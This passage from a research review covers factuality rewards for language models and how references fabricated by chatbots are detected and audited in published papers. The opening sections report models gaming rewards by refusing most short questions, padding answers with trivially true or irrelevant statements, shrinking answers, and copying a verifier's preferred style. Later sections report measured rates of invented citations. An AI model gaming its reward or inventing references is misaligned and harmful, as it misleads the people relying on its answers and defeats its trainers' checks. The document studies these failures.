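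On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know", because that answer contradicts nothing and earns the full reward. It declined to answer 55 per cent of PopQA questions. Right answers fell from about 20 to 18 per cent of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it was right 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

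The model trained on VeriScore learned to write trivially true general statements and to add correct but irrelevant information, both of which CORE is meant to catch. Its training stopped after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because answer quality was getting worse, so the error rates are not quite comparable.

The two rewards treat unresolved claims differently, but the contradiction reward also judges the whole answer instead of separate claims and gives no partial credit. Chen and colleagues therefore tried versions in between. Forgiving unresolved claims was not enough by itself to make a good reward. When the reward was the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model raised it with correct but less relevant statements, and its quality score fell. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50 per cent also lowered quality. A 0–10 factuality rating by the same verifier led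 the model to copy the styles the verifier favoured.

Even the all-or-nothing reward worked only with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. In one test with a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The paper lists the weaker setting for the main run with the 8B model, so the penalty needed may depend on the model.

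The training questions also had plentiful evidence. The researchers discarded any question for which they could collect fewer than three web pages, and they found those pages by searching with an existing chatbot's answer. Pages found this way are likely to cover what a good answer would mention, and less likely to cover an invented detail such as the slide rule. If no page contradicted any answer to a question, every answer would earn the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from that question. The improvement on biographies suggests that some of the caution carried over to other subjects, but the experiment did not directly test whether a model trained this way would stop inventing details about people like Ilse Varga.

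### A reward that leaves unresolved claims out of its training data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used a verifier with three labels, but only to prepare for training. They had a model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims and checked these against Wikipedia. Supported claims went into a checklist of facts for each question, averaging about eleven items. Supported and refuted claims also served as examples for a second model, which learned to estimate from memory whether a claim is true. They left claims labelled "not enough information" out of both the checklists and the examples.

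The counts from this step are useful in themselves because models of three sizes answered largely the same questions and the checker used the same Wikipedia for all of them.

| Model | Claims checked | Supported | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 682,816 | 73.0% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 693,049 | 79.6% | 3.8% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 662,510 | 80.3% | 3.6% | 16.0% |

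Wikipedia was equally complete for every row, so the smallest model's extra unresolved claims probably include some that it invented. The larger models may also have chosen better-documented facts, which would leave them with fewer unresolved claims.

During training, an answer earned a reward for covering the checklist, another for not contradicting it, and a third equal to the average truth estimate for its claims. Calculating the reward required no search and took about an eighth as long as FACTSCORE. But the estimator had to judge every claim in an answer, including kinds that were missing from its training examples because Wikipedia could not settle them. Its accuracy of about 83 per cent was measured on claims with definite verdicts, so it doesn't show how well the estimator recognises invented details for which no evidence can be found.

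Varying the reward weights changed how the 14B model wrote. The table gives results on biographies and on LongWiki, the part of HalluLens that asks for longer answers on subjects in Wikipedia. It also gives how often GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on a third set of questions, LongFact.

| Reward | Supported share, biographies | Supported share, LongWiki | Supported claims per LongWiki answer (at most 32 counted) | Preferred by the judge |
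|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 21 | – |
| FACTSCORE | 54.8% | 47.3% | 17 | 54.7% |
| Truth estimate only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 12 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 22 | 95.0% |
| All three combined | 61.2% | 55.2% | 22 | 94.6% |

The truth estimate alone produced the most accurate answers, but they contained little more than half as many supported claims as before. The checklist alone kept the detail without making the answers more accurate. The combination improved accuracy and kept the detail, but its answers were much less accurate than those produced with the truth estimate alone. Answers grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training, and a length penalty kept them from growing without limit.

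In a published example about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the trained model correctly gave her birthday, Oxford college and American law school, all of which the original model had got wrong. Some of the answer's extra length came from several general statements that are nearly impossible to refute and would fit many prominent lawyers, such as that she often speaks at international forums.

The last column of the table shows that the judge overwhelmingly preferred answers from the checklist-only model, whose supported share on LongWiki was slightly lower than the original's, and usually rejected those from the most accurate model. Chen and colleagues saw a similar preference. When they corrected the factual error in one sample answer, a language model rating answers from 0 to 10 raised the answer's score by only 0.1. Using that kind of rating as the reward increased the error rate on long answers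 from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers also like detail and seldom check it, training on their ratings would encourage plausible inventions.

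## Checking whether a cited work exists

Invented references are easier to catch than most invented details because published works normally appear in bibliographic databases. An existence check is a search of these databases for the cited work. It can expose fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, and often finds reference errors, where the work is real but some of its details are wrong.

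### From a line of text to a verdict

Suppose the biography of Varga cites "Footbridges of the Maros valley", by J. Kerekes and P. Molnár, from the 2019 volume of a journal of engineering history. The reference ends with a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for a work.

A checking program first has to find the reference in the document and split it into title, authors, venue and year. This can be difficult because citation styles differ and PDFs break entries across lines and pages. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) uses a small tagging model that gives each piece of an entry one of 18 labels, such as author, title or journal. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead in *Hallucination Detector*, and warn that it can split the same reference differently in two runs, which sometimes changes the verdict.

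The program then looks up the identifier. If the DOI leads to a different work, the reference contains at least one error. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. If the DOI leads nowhere, the model may have invented it, or a typist or the extraction step may have added a stray character.

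Most checkers also search for the title. Crossref holds the records that publishers register with their DOIs, and Semantic Scholar indexes papers from many publishers. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) reports that Crossref covers more than 140 million works and Semantic Scholar more than 200 million. OpenAlex combines Crossref with PubMed, arXiv and other collections. DBLP covers computer science, and PubMed covers biomedicine.

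A search returns the closest titles it can find, so the program needs a rule for what counts as a match. Many programs use the Levenshtein distance, lev(*a*, *b*), which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − lev(*a*, *b*) / (length of the longer string)

If the closest record were "Footbridges of the Tisza valley", five of the 31 characters would differ and the similarity would be 0.84. Sakai and colleagues require 0.9, as do Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *GhostCite*, so both programs would reject the match. They would also reject a real work cited without its subtitle if the subtitle makes up more than a tenth of the full title. They would accept a long invented title that differs from a real one by a word or two.

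Comparing the authors catches many of the inventions that a title search accepts. Neralla and colleagues combine three similarities, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

Their program labels a reference verified at 80 or above, partial from 60 to 79, and likely hallucinated below 60. They tested it on 100 fabricated references that had appeared in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The fabricated titles were often close to real ones, with an average similarity of 62. The listed authors rarely matched, and their average similarity was 3.5 in the references labeled likely hallucinated. An exact title with the right venue and invented authors scores 75, so the program labels it partial. But if the extraction step finds no authors or venue, the title's score replaces the missing ones, so an exact title alone scores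 100.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) scores a match by weighting the title at 0.6, the authors at 0.2 and the year at 0.2, and confirms it at 80 out of 100. A citation with a real title, the right year and entirely invented authors scores exactly 80, so it passes, but a slightly higher threshold would reject it.

### "Not found" and "fake"

If nothing matches, the program still has to choose a label. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, wrote instructions for a chatbot to try misspelt, shortened and translated versions of the title, then answer only "exists" or "not found". They recommend that a person review every reference that fails, because databases have gaps. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, never counts a failed lookup as proof that a work does not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit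 of research on computing education, counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and it also contained verifiably false bibliographic information.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system first compares a reference with those it has already verified and accepts it if it finds a close enough match. Otherwise it searches the web, and a language model judges whether the pages confirm the reference. If they don't, the system searches Google Scholar, publishers' pages and similar sources, and the model judges again. A reference that fails this last check is labelled "fake". The formal rule gives the same label to a reference with no database entry and to one whose title, authors, identifier, venue or year conflicts with the record. The model can return "inconclusive" after the web search but not after the last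 check, so the system counts every unresolved reference as an error.

The results on references from real manuscripts were good. Shi and colleagues compared their system with general-purpose language models and GPTZero, a commercial detector.

| Checker | Fake references caught (of 467) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 2,889) |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) |
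| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) |

However, the answer key follows nearly the same rule as the system. The annotators labelled a reference as hallucinated if they found no matching record or if an essential detail was wrong. The system and the key could therefore both label a real report as fake because no database lists it, and the test would count this mistake as a success. Such cases may be few, because the annotators searched publishers' and institutions' websites as well as databases, and dropped references on which they could not agree.

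"Fake" is also a broad term here. Shi and colleagues built a second test set by altering real references, and in 1,500 of its 2,500 fakes only the authors, venue, year or identifier was wrong. Most of these would count as reference errors, because a reader could still find the work. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in this set, which came from clean bibliographic records. It wrongly flagged almost half of the sound references from real manuscripts, where details are often incomplete or badly formatted.

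### Where an empty search is weak evidence

Almost every fabricated reference fails to match anything, so by Bayes' rule an empty search multiplies the odds that the work exists by roughly the share of real works that the search misses. If the search misses 2 per cent of real works, the odds fall to about a fiftieth, but if it misses 60 per cent, they fall by only about 40 per cent.

Books, technical reports and software often have no DOI, and the main databases cover them unevenly. Xu and colleagues therefore search the general web when the databases return nothing. Shi and colleagues require a word-for-word title match for academic works but relax this rule for web pages, datasets and software, which may have no fixed title. A web search can find a fabricated reference in the bibliography of a paper that has already cited it, so Shi and colleagues instruct their judge to reject such evidence.

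Abbonato points out that Crossref may lack preprints, older works and regional journals. A very new paper may not be in any index yet. Searches for non-English works can also fail because an author may cite a translated title that no record contains.

Sometimes a search misses a real work because the database doesn't cover its subject. HalluCiteChecker runs offline, which prevents confidential manuscripts from leaking during peer review. By default it searches only DBLP, arXiv and the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers on computational linguistics. It would flag many famous medical articles because none of the three lists them. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, OpenAlex found 548 real works from outside biomedicine that a purely biomedical search could have missed.

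A search can also fail because the program misread the reference. The first version of İlter's audit reported 939 "phantom" citations in survey papers on language models, partly because its program had copied extra text onto the ends of valid DOIs. On re-examination, none of the 939 was fabricated. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk: when every search fails, they have a language model extract the reference's details again and then repeat the searches.

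Naser had a language model with web access look for 75 references that his program had classed as hallucinated, and it found that 8 were real. It also confirmed 71 of 75 that the program had called probable matches. The program had searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, so even a search of three large databases failed to find or match some real works.

### Court decisions

Language models invent court cases too. Neralla and colleagues cite earlier research that found invented cases in more than half of model responses, and other research that found them in the answers of commercial legal tools that search before answering.

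A checker can test a case citation in much the same way, using a case-law database instead of Crossref. The test can be more decisive because a citation usually gives the volume and page of the printed report where the decision begins. In the United States, for example, "347 U.S. 483" means page 483 of volume 347 of the *United States Reports*, where *Brown v. Board of Education* begins. If a generated legal brief gives that location for some other case, the checker can refute the citation instead of merely failing to find the case.

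If a legal citation gives only the names of the parties, the checker may have nothing to go on except a failure to find the case. For a supposed US Supreme Court decision, this is strong evidence that the case doesn't exist, because every major case-law database contains that court's opinions. It is much weaker evidence for trial court rulings, many of which never appear in a printed report, and for recent decisions that have a docket number but no volume and page yet. In those situations the checker needs the court's own records.

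### How often chatbots invent references

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. According to Naser, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. Three studies from 2026 tested many more models without letting them search the web, or at least without requiring them to.

| Study | Task | Models | Share of references invented |
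|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Literature reviews on 42 topics | 2 | 18% to 55% |
| Naser | References in four academic fields | 10 | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | References in 40 areas of computer science | 13 | 14.2% to 94.9% |
| Topaz and colleagues | The missing reference in 69 biomedical passages | 26 | 10.2% to 98.4% |

Newer models do not always invent fewer references. In Naser's test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini invented 11.4 per cent of its references, compared with 45.3 per cent for the older GPT-4o-mini. But Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for the older Haiku 3.5. Naser's percentages are somewhat too high, because he counted probable matches as invented, and most of the probable matches he checked were real.

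In the study by Topaz and colleagues, which model has the lowest fabrication rate depends on whether refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2 per cent of its responses but declined to give one in 52.1 per cent. When it did give a reference, it fabricated it 21.3 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and fabricated 13.0 per cent, so its rate is higher than that of Opus 4.8 when refusals are counted and lower when they are excluded.

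A reference can name a real paper and still get its details wrong. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77 per cent of responses. In those responses, Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly 79 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 29 per cent. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Across all 26 models, only 14.9 per cent of responses were correct in every detail.

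These figures may overstate how often models fabricate references in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a fabricated one from a published paper, so there may have been no real work that fitted the passage well. Many of the models were also small. For the five models released in 2026, the fabricated share was 35.3 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent overall.

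Models invent more references on subjects with less literature. Naser cites a study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. Another study he cites found rates above 80 per cent for questions about lower-income countries. That study checked references only against Crossref, so the high rate may partly reflect Crossref's thinner coverage of journals published in those countries.

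All ten models Naser tested invented more references when he asked for "recent and influential" works than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. None gave a formal citation when he asked about the same topics without requesting references. He also found a way to screen references without a database. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6 per cent of the time. This test favours famous works, and a real but obscure article that only one model cites would fail it.

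### Five tools and 104 references

Anyone can now run a chatbot's list of references through a free checker. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had reviewed each reference by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 sound.

| Tool | Databases | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
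|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | At least nine sources, including PubMed and arXiv | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

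HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were no evidence of a problem in this test. It is designed for papers in the format of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and other layouts may have caused errors. For the other four tools, a flag roughly doubled the odds that a reference was problematic. RefChecker's approvals were more informative than its flags, because it approved 35 sound references and only one problematic one.

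HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors. Its three collections leave out most fields, so it can also flag real works. CheckIfExist may flag too much as well. When the first match looks doubtful, it compares the author lists in three databases and treats an author who appears in only one as possibly fabricated. If only Crossref lists a work, this applies to all of its real authors.

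Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built RefChecker for *Phantom References*, an audit of computer-science conferences. The audit counted only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists, and it searched the web again for any reference that the databases could not resolve. RefChecker also reports errors and warnings about minor details. Badalova and Mayr do not separate errors from warnings, so some of the tool's 36 false flags may have been warnings about a year or a venue.

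Other tests do not report how often sound references are flagged by mistake. Neralla and colleagues report that their program flagged 94 of 100 fabricated references, but the set contained no sound ones. Ali and Elawady placed 10 non-existent works among 100 references. Claude flagged all 10 and Gemini flagged 9, but the paper does not report how many sound references the chatbots flagged.

### Three fabricated references in a thousand

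About a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test were problematic. Fabricated references are far rarer in published papers, and estimates for several large collections put them at between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent in 2025. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 references are fabricated and that Hallucinator performs as it did in the test:

- It flags 3 × 29/33, or about 3, of the fabricated references.
- It flags 997 × 28/71, or about 393, of the sound ones.

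Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct, and an editor who rejected every flagged reference would reject more than a hundred real works for each invented one. The tool would still save work, because a person would have to check about 396 references instead of 1,000. The other four tools would produce between about 280 false flags (HalluCiteChecker) and about 740 (HalRef).

When a search fails to find a reference, the reference can be probably real or probably fabricated, depending on where it comes from. The table gives the probability that such a reference is real, assuming that the search never finds a match for a fabricated one.

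| Source of the reference | The search misses 2% of real works | The search misses 40% of real works |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that invents 400 references in 1,000 | 3% | 38% |
| Published papers with 3 fabricated references in 1,000 | 87% | 99% |

If a good search cannot find a reference, the cited work is almost certainly invented when the reference came straight from a chatbot, but probably exists when it came from a published paper. For even half of the "not found" verdicts on references from published papers to be correct, the search would have to miss no more than about 3 in 1,000 real works.

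The five tools may do better elsewhere than they did on these 104 references. One document supplied 65 of them, including 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so a single awkward layout or unusual subject could have shaped the results. Even if the documents were typical, there were only 71 sound references, so Hallucinator's rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 51 per cent. The problematic references also included wrong titles, mismatched authors and outdated publication details, so the results don't only measure how well the tools catch works that do not exist.

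A much larger run suggests that false flags can be far less common. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in published computer-science papers, using DBLP, Google Scholar, a web search and a second attempt at extraction before calling any reference invalid. Their program flagged only 2,530, about 1 in 900. It compared only titles, so it ignored the author and venue mismatches that other tools report, and its databases cover computer science well. Even so, 16 people who spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand confirmed only 739 of them, or 29 per cent, as invalid.

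## Audits of published papers for fabricated references

Most references in published papers that a search fails to find turn out to be real. Nobody can check millions of them by hand, so a large audit needs a rule for the references that the search can't settle. Two large audits in 2026 used different rules. One checked only references with an identifier, while the other counted every title it couldn't match and subtracted the number of failures it would have expected before language models came into use.

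### References that carry an identifier

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the first audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. They checked nearly 2.5 million papers, published between January 2023 and February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method. A program looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the record it found with the details in the reference. Filters removed false mismatches, such as those caused by a shortened title, and the program searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It labelled a reference as fabricated if none of them listed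 the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under a different identifier.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two. In an extreme case, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 article on urinary surgery were fabricated. All 18 fit the article's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors.

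The papers contained 125.6 million references, but only 97.1 million had an identifier that the program could check. The team excluded the other 28.5 million, or 23 per cent. This follows the rule of leaving unresolved claims out of the denominator and relies on the same assumption, that fabrication is equally common among the excluded references. If so, they contain about 1,200 more fabricated ones.

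The references excluded for lacking an identifier probably include many more fabrications. A real journal article usually has an identifier that a publisher can look up and attach, while an invented article has none unless somebody makes one up or software attaches the identifier of a real work with a similar title. Many of the excluded references must be real books, reports and web pages, so a missing identifier is weak evidence that any one of them is fabricated. But if just 1 in 1,000 is, the audit missed 28,500 fabricated references, seven times as many as it counted.

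A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) made a similar objection. The reader had found a 2025 materials-science article with at least nine suspicious references whose DOIs led nowhere, including one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit could not have counted them, because PubMed does not index the journal. One example doesn't show how common such articles are, but it illustrates what the method leaves out.

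The program also makes mistakes on the references it does check. CIDRAP gives its precision as 91 per cent, which means that about nine in ten of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. If that applies to the published count, about 360 of the 4,046 references are real works. Practical Neurology, a trade publication, lists among the limitations that the validation estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that the program catches. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the validation covered 500 records but that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

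### Subtracting the old rate

The second team, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), searched for references by title, so they did not need identifiers. Their paper, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, is by a different team from *WildHallucinations*. Their 111 million references came from preprints and working papers on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities), and from a 10 per cent sample of recent published articles in PubMed Central.

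A first search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex left 4.9 per cent of the titles unmatched. Many of these were not academic works, and removing them with a language model lowered the figure to 2.33 per cent. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search lowered it to 1.54 per cent, and a lookup in Google Scholar then resolved some of the rest. Of 111 million references, 1.54 per cent is about 1.7 million. Chatbots can't have produced all of these, because some come from papers written before ChatGPT existed.

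Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched rate had risen. They used a regression, but the idea is a subtraction. Suppose that an archive contained 1,000,000 references in 2021 and that 10,000 of them matched nothing, a rate of 1 per cent. In 2025 it has 2,000,000 references, of which 28,000 match nothing. At the old rate there would have been 20,000 failures, so the excess is

28,000 − 1% × 2,000,000 = 8,000

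or 0.4 per cent of all the references from 2025. Zhao and colleagues call this excess "hallucinated citations". The subtraction cannot identify which 8,000 of the 28,000 they are. It can only give each unmatched reference a probability of 8,000/28,000, or 29 per cent, of belonging to the excess. This is an estimate of *q*, the share of unresolved claims that are false, which the published scoring rules simply assume.

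The estimate assumes that the old rate would have stayed the same between 2021 and 2025 without language models. Even a small change in that rate would make the estimated excess wrong.

| Unmatched rate in 2025 without language models | Failures to expect | Estimated fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 16,000 | 12,000 (0.6%) |
| 1.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 (0.4%) |
| 1.2% | 24,000 | 4,000 (0.2%) |
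| 1.4% | 28,000 | 0 |

The old rate might have risen if authors had begun to cite more software, datasets or very recent preprints, which databases cover less well, or if more papers had come from fields with poor coverage. A change in how an archive stores reference lists could have the same effect. The rate might also have fallen as databases grew. Zhao and colleagues also treat a title as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it consistently. A fabricated reference will eventually pass that test if enough authors copy it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations in other papers.

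There is good evidence that the old rate held steady enough for the method to work. It was fairly stable until late 2022 in all four collections, which differ in subject and file format. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Across arXiv subfields, the estimated rate of fabrication was higher where abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44), and a gradual change in database coverage would not easily explain that pattern. But the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields, and a drift of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points in the old rate would still matter for the smaller estimates.

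| Collection | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in the whole of 2025 by assuming that the trend continued to December. They say this is very likely a lower bound, because their search tolerates spelling and formatting errors and considers only the title. That is right as long as the old rate did not rise.

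The SSRN rate is the least reliable of the four. Dividing 767 by 1.91 per cent gives about 40,000 references for that month, while SSRN averaged around 400,000 a month if its data cover the same years as arXiv's. If the database did not yet have the reference lists for most of the August papers, the rate covers only the papers whose lists arrived first. SSRN papers also cite many court cases, books and reports that a title search handles badly, although the subtraction should remove most of that effect.

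### One paper in 277 and 0.27 per cent of references

One paper in 277 is 0.36 per cent of papers, which looks close to the 0.27 per cent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. But the first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of references. Papers in the PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each. If every reference had a 0.27 per cent chance of being an invention, independently of the others, the share of papers with at least one would be

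1 − (1 − 0.0027)⁵¹ = 13%

At the same per-reference rate, 5 per cent of papers with 20 references would contain at least one fabricated reference, as would 24 per cent of papers with 100. If fabricated references were clustered, always ten to a paper, only 1.4 per cent of the 51-reference papers would contain any. The per-paper rate can therefore rise while the per-reference rate stays the same, either because reference lists have grown longer or because fabrication has spread from a few papers to many.

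Even within the Lancet audit, the size of the increase depends on whether one counts papers or references. Tay, who heads data services at a Singapore university library, separates the two measures. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025, and then to 56.9 in early 2026. News reports quoted the more than twelvefold increase between 2023 and the last quarter of 2025.

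The two audits can be compared on the same scale by using the average number of references per paper in each.

| | Lancet audit, last quarter of 2025 | Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 51 | about 1,390 |
| Fabricated references per 100,000 checked | about 13 | 270 |

The audits differ by a factor of 20 or more on largely the same literature. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabricated references for a single month in PubMed Central as Topaz's team counted in more than three years, though the Topaz audit, published in the Lancet, covered only the open-access part.

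The references without an identifier could explain the whole gap. An average paper in the Lancet audit had about 50 references, and the audit left out the 11 or so that had no identifier. If Zhao and colleagues' rate is right, an average paper contains about 0.14 fabricated references, but the Lancet audit found only 0.005 per paper. If the rest were all among the 11 left out, a little over 1 per cent of those would be fabricated. That is plausible, because references without an identifier are the most likely to be fabricated, but nobody has tested it on a random sample of them. Part of the gap may also come from fabricated references that the Lancet team's filters discarded, or from a rise in the ordinary unmatched rate that the subtraction wrongly attributes to language models.

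The direction of change is much more certain than its size, because the two methods have different weaknesses and both show a steep rise from about the middle of 2024.

### Conference papers

Audits of computer-science conferences cover fewer papers, so people can confirm individual cases. GPTZero, the company whose detector Shi and colleagues tested, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, out of a total of 5,290 according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. GPTZero published 100 fabricated references that its staff had checked by hand, and counted 51 papers containing them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the same references by type and counted 53 papers, about 1 per cent of those scanned. Neralla and colleagues summarise the result as a large majority of complete inventions and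 a sizeable group of distorted real references.

Anyone can look up each of the 100, so they are good evidence that such references passed peer review, but poor evidence of how often this happens. GPTZero reports hundreds of fabricated references in these papers, so the published list is a minimum. Because the list includes only confirmed cases, it also leaves out false alarms, which were common in Shi and colleagues' test. GPTZero sells the checker, and The Decoder points out that the scan helped promote it.

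Russinovich and colleagues estimate a much higher rate for the same conference, with roughly one paper in twenty at NeurIPS 2025 containing at least two "likely hallucinated" references. They estimate a similar rate for the computer-security conference USENIX Security 2025. Their definition includes real works cited with a substantially wrong author list, and "likely" is a weaker standard than confirmation by a person. They also found such references in award-winning papers.

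They also report in their abstract that usually less than 1 per cent of references fail, which is compatible with one paper in twenty having two or more failures. If failures were spread at random across papers with 50 references each, a failure rate of 0.7 per cent would give 5 per cent of papers two or more. Some of the papers had five or more failures, so the actual rate per reference could be lower still.

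In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), who also made HalluCiteChecker, examined every paper from three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one fabricated reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025. According to *Testing Our Foundations*, Sakai and colleagues verified their candidates by hand, and the number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

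### What happened to the flagged references

*Testing Our Foundations* gives the fullest account of how an audit narrows down a long list of suspect references. It collected 113,588 references from 5,225 papers on computing education published since 2021, and tried to match each one to a record in the digital library of the ACM, a large publisher of computing research. It found no match for 73,968 of them, or 65 per cent, mostly because other publishers had issued the works.

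The researchers kept the 904 of these unmatched references that seemed to cite a computing-education conference or journal, for which the library should have had a record. They found titles for all but 239 in Semantic Scholar. They added 225 references whose titles matched a real ACM publication but whose author lists did not. These 225 came from a list of 828 author mismatches. In 229 of the others, the published paper gave the reference correctly and the library's copy was wrong.

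The researchers then searched for each of the 464 suspect references by hand, and a second person checked those without a credible record. Only 30, or 6 per cent, met their definition of a hallucinated reference. The other 434 may not all be sound, because the definition required verifiably false details as well as a failed search. But at most 13 of the 239 titles that Semantic Scholar could not find were for entirely invented works. The search also excluded about 73,000 unmatched references to works outside computing education, so it would have missed a fabricated psychology article.

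The share of suspects that survives a check by hand differs greatly between audits.

| Audit | References flagged | Confirmed by hand as invalid or fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, computer-science conferences | 2,530 | 739 (29%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations*, computing education | 464 | 30 (6%) |
| İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, surveys of language models | 939 | None |

These percentages depend on how much each program had filtered out before a person checked the references, so they do not measure how common fabricated references are in the literature. The 91 per cent precision of the Lancet audit, for example, applies to references that several searches had already failed to find.

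İlter's first version, which lacked the check, reported that 17 per cent of 5,514 references in 50 survey papers were "phantoms". İlter attributed 78.5 per cent of the phantoms to errors in extracting text from PDFs, and only 48 references resembled nothing in the databases. The program also failed to classify another 1,780 references. İlter assumed that 30 per cent of these were invalid, raised the estimate to 26.7 per cent and called the original 17 per cent a likely lower bound. None of the phantoms proved to be an invention, so the 17 per cent came only from counting the program's failures as phantoms.

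Hand checks also reveal fabricated references that a title search would accept. Of the 30 in computing education, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on programming and AI but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Zhao and colleagues' method would count such a reference as real. They argue these cases are relatively few, but in this small sample they were the majority. The Lancet audit would probably have missed many of them too, because it counted a reference as "fabricated" only if its title matched no publication.

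### Fabricated references that never reach a journal

Audits of published papers leave out manuscripts that moderators and editors reject. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimated that by August 2025, 2.2 per cent of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But because only a minority of manuscripts are rejected, an estimated 78.8 per cent of the fabricated references still appeared on arXiv.

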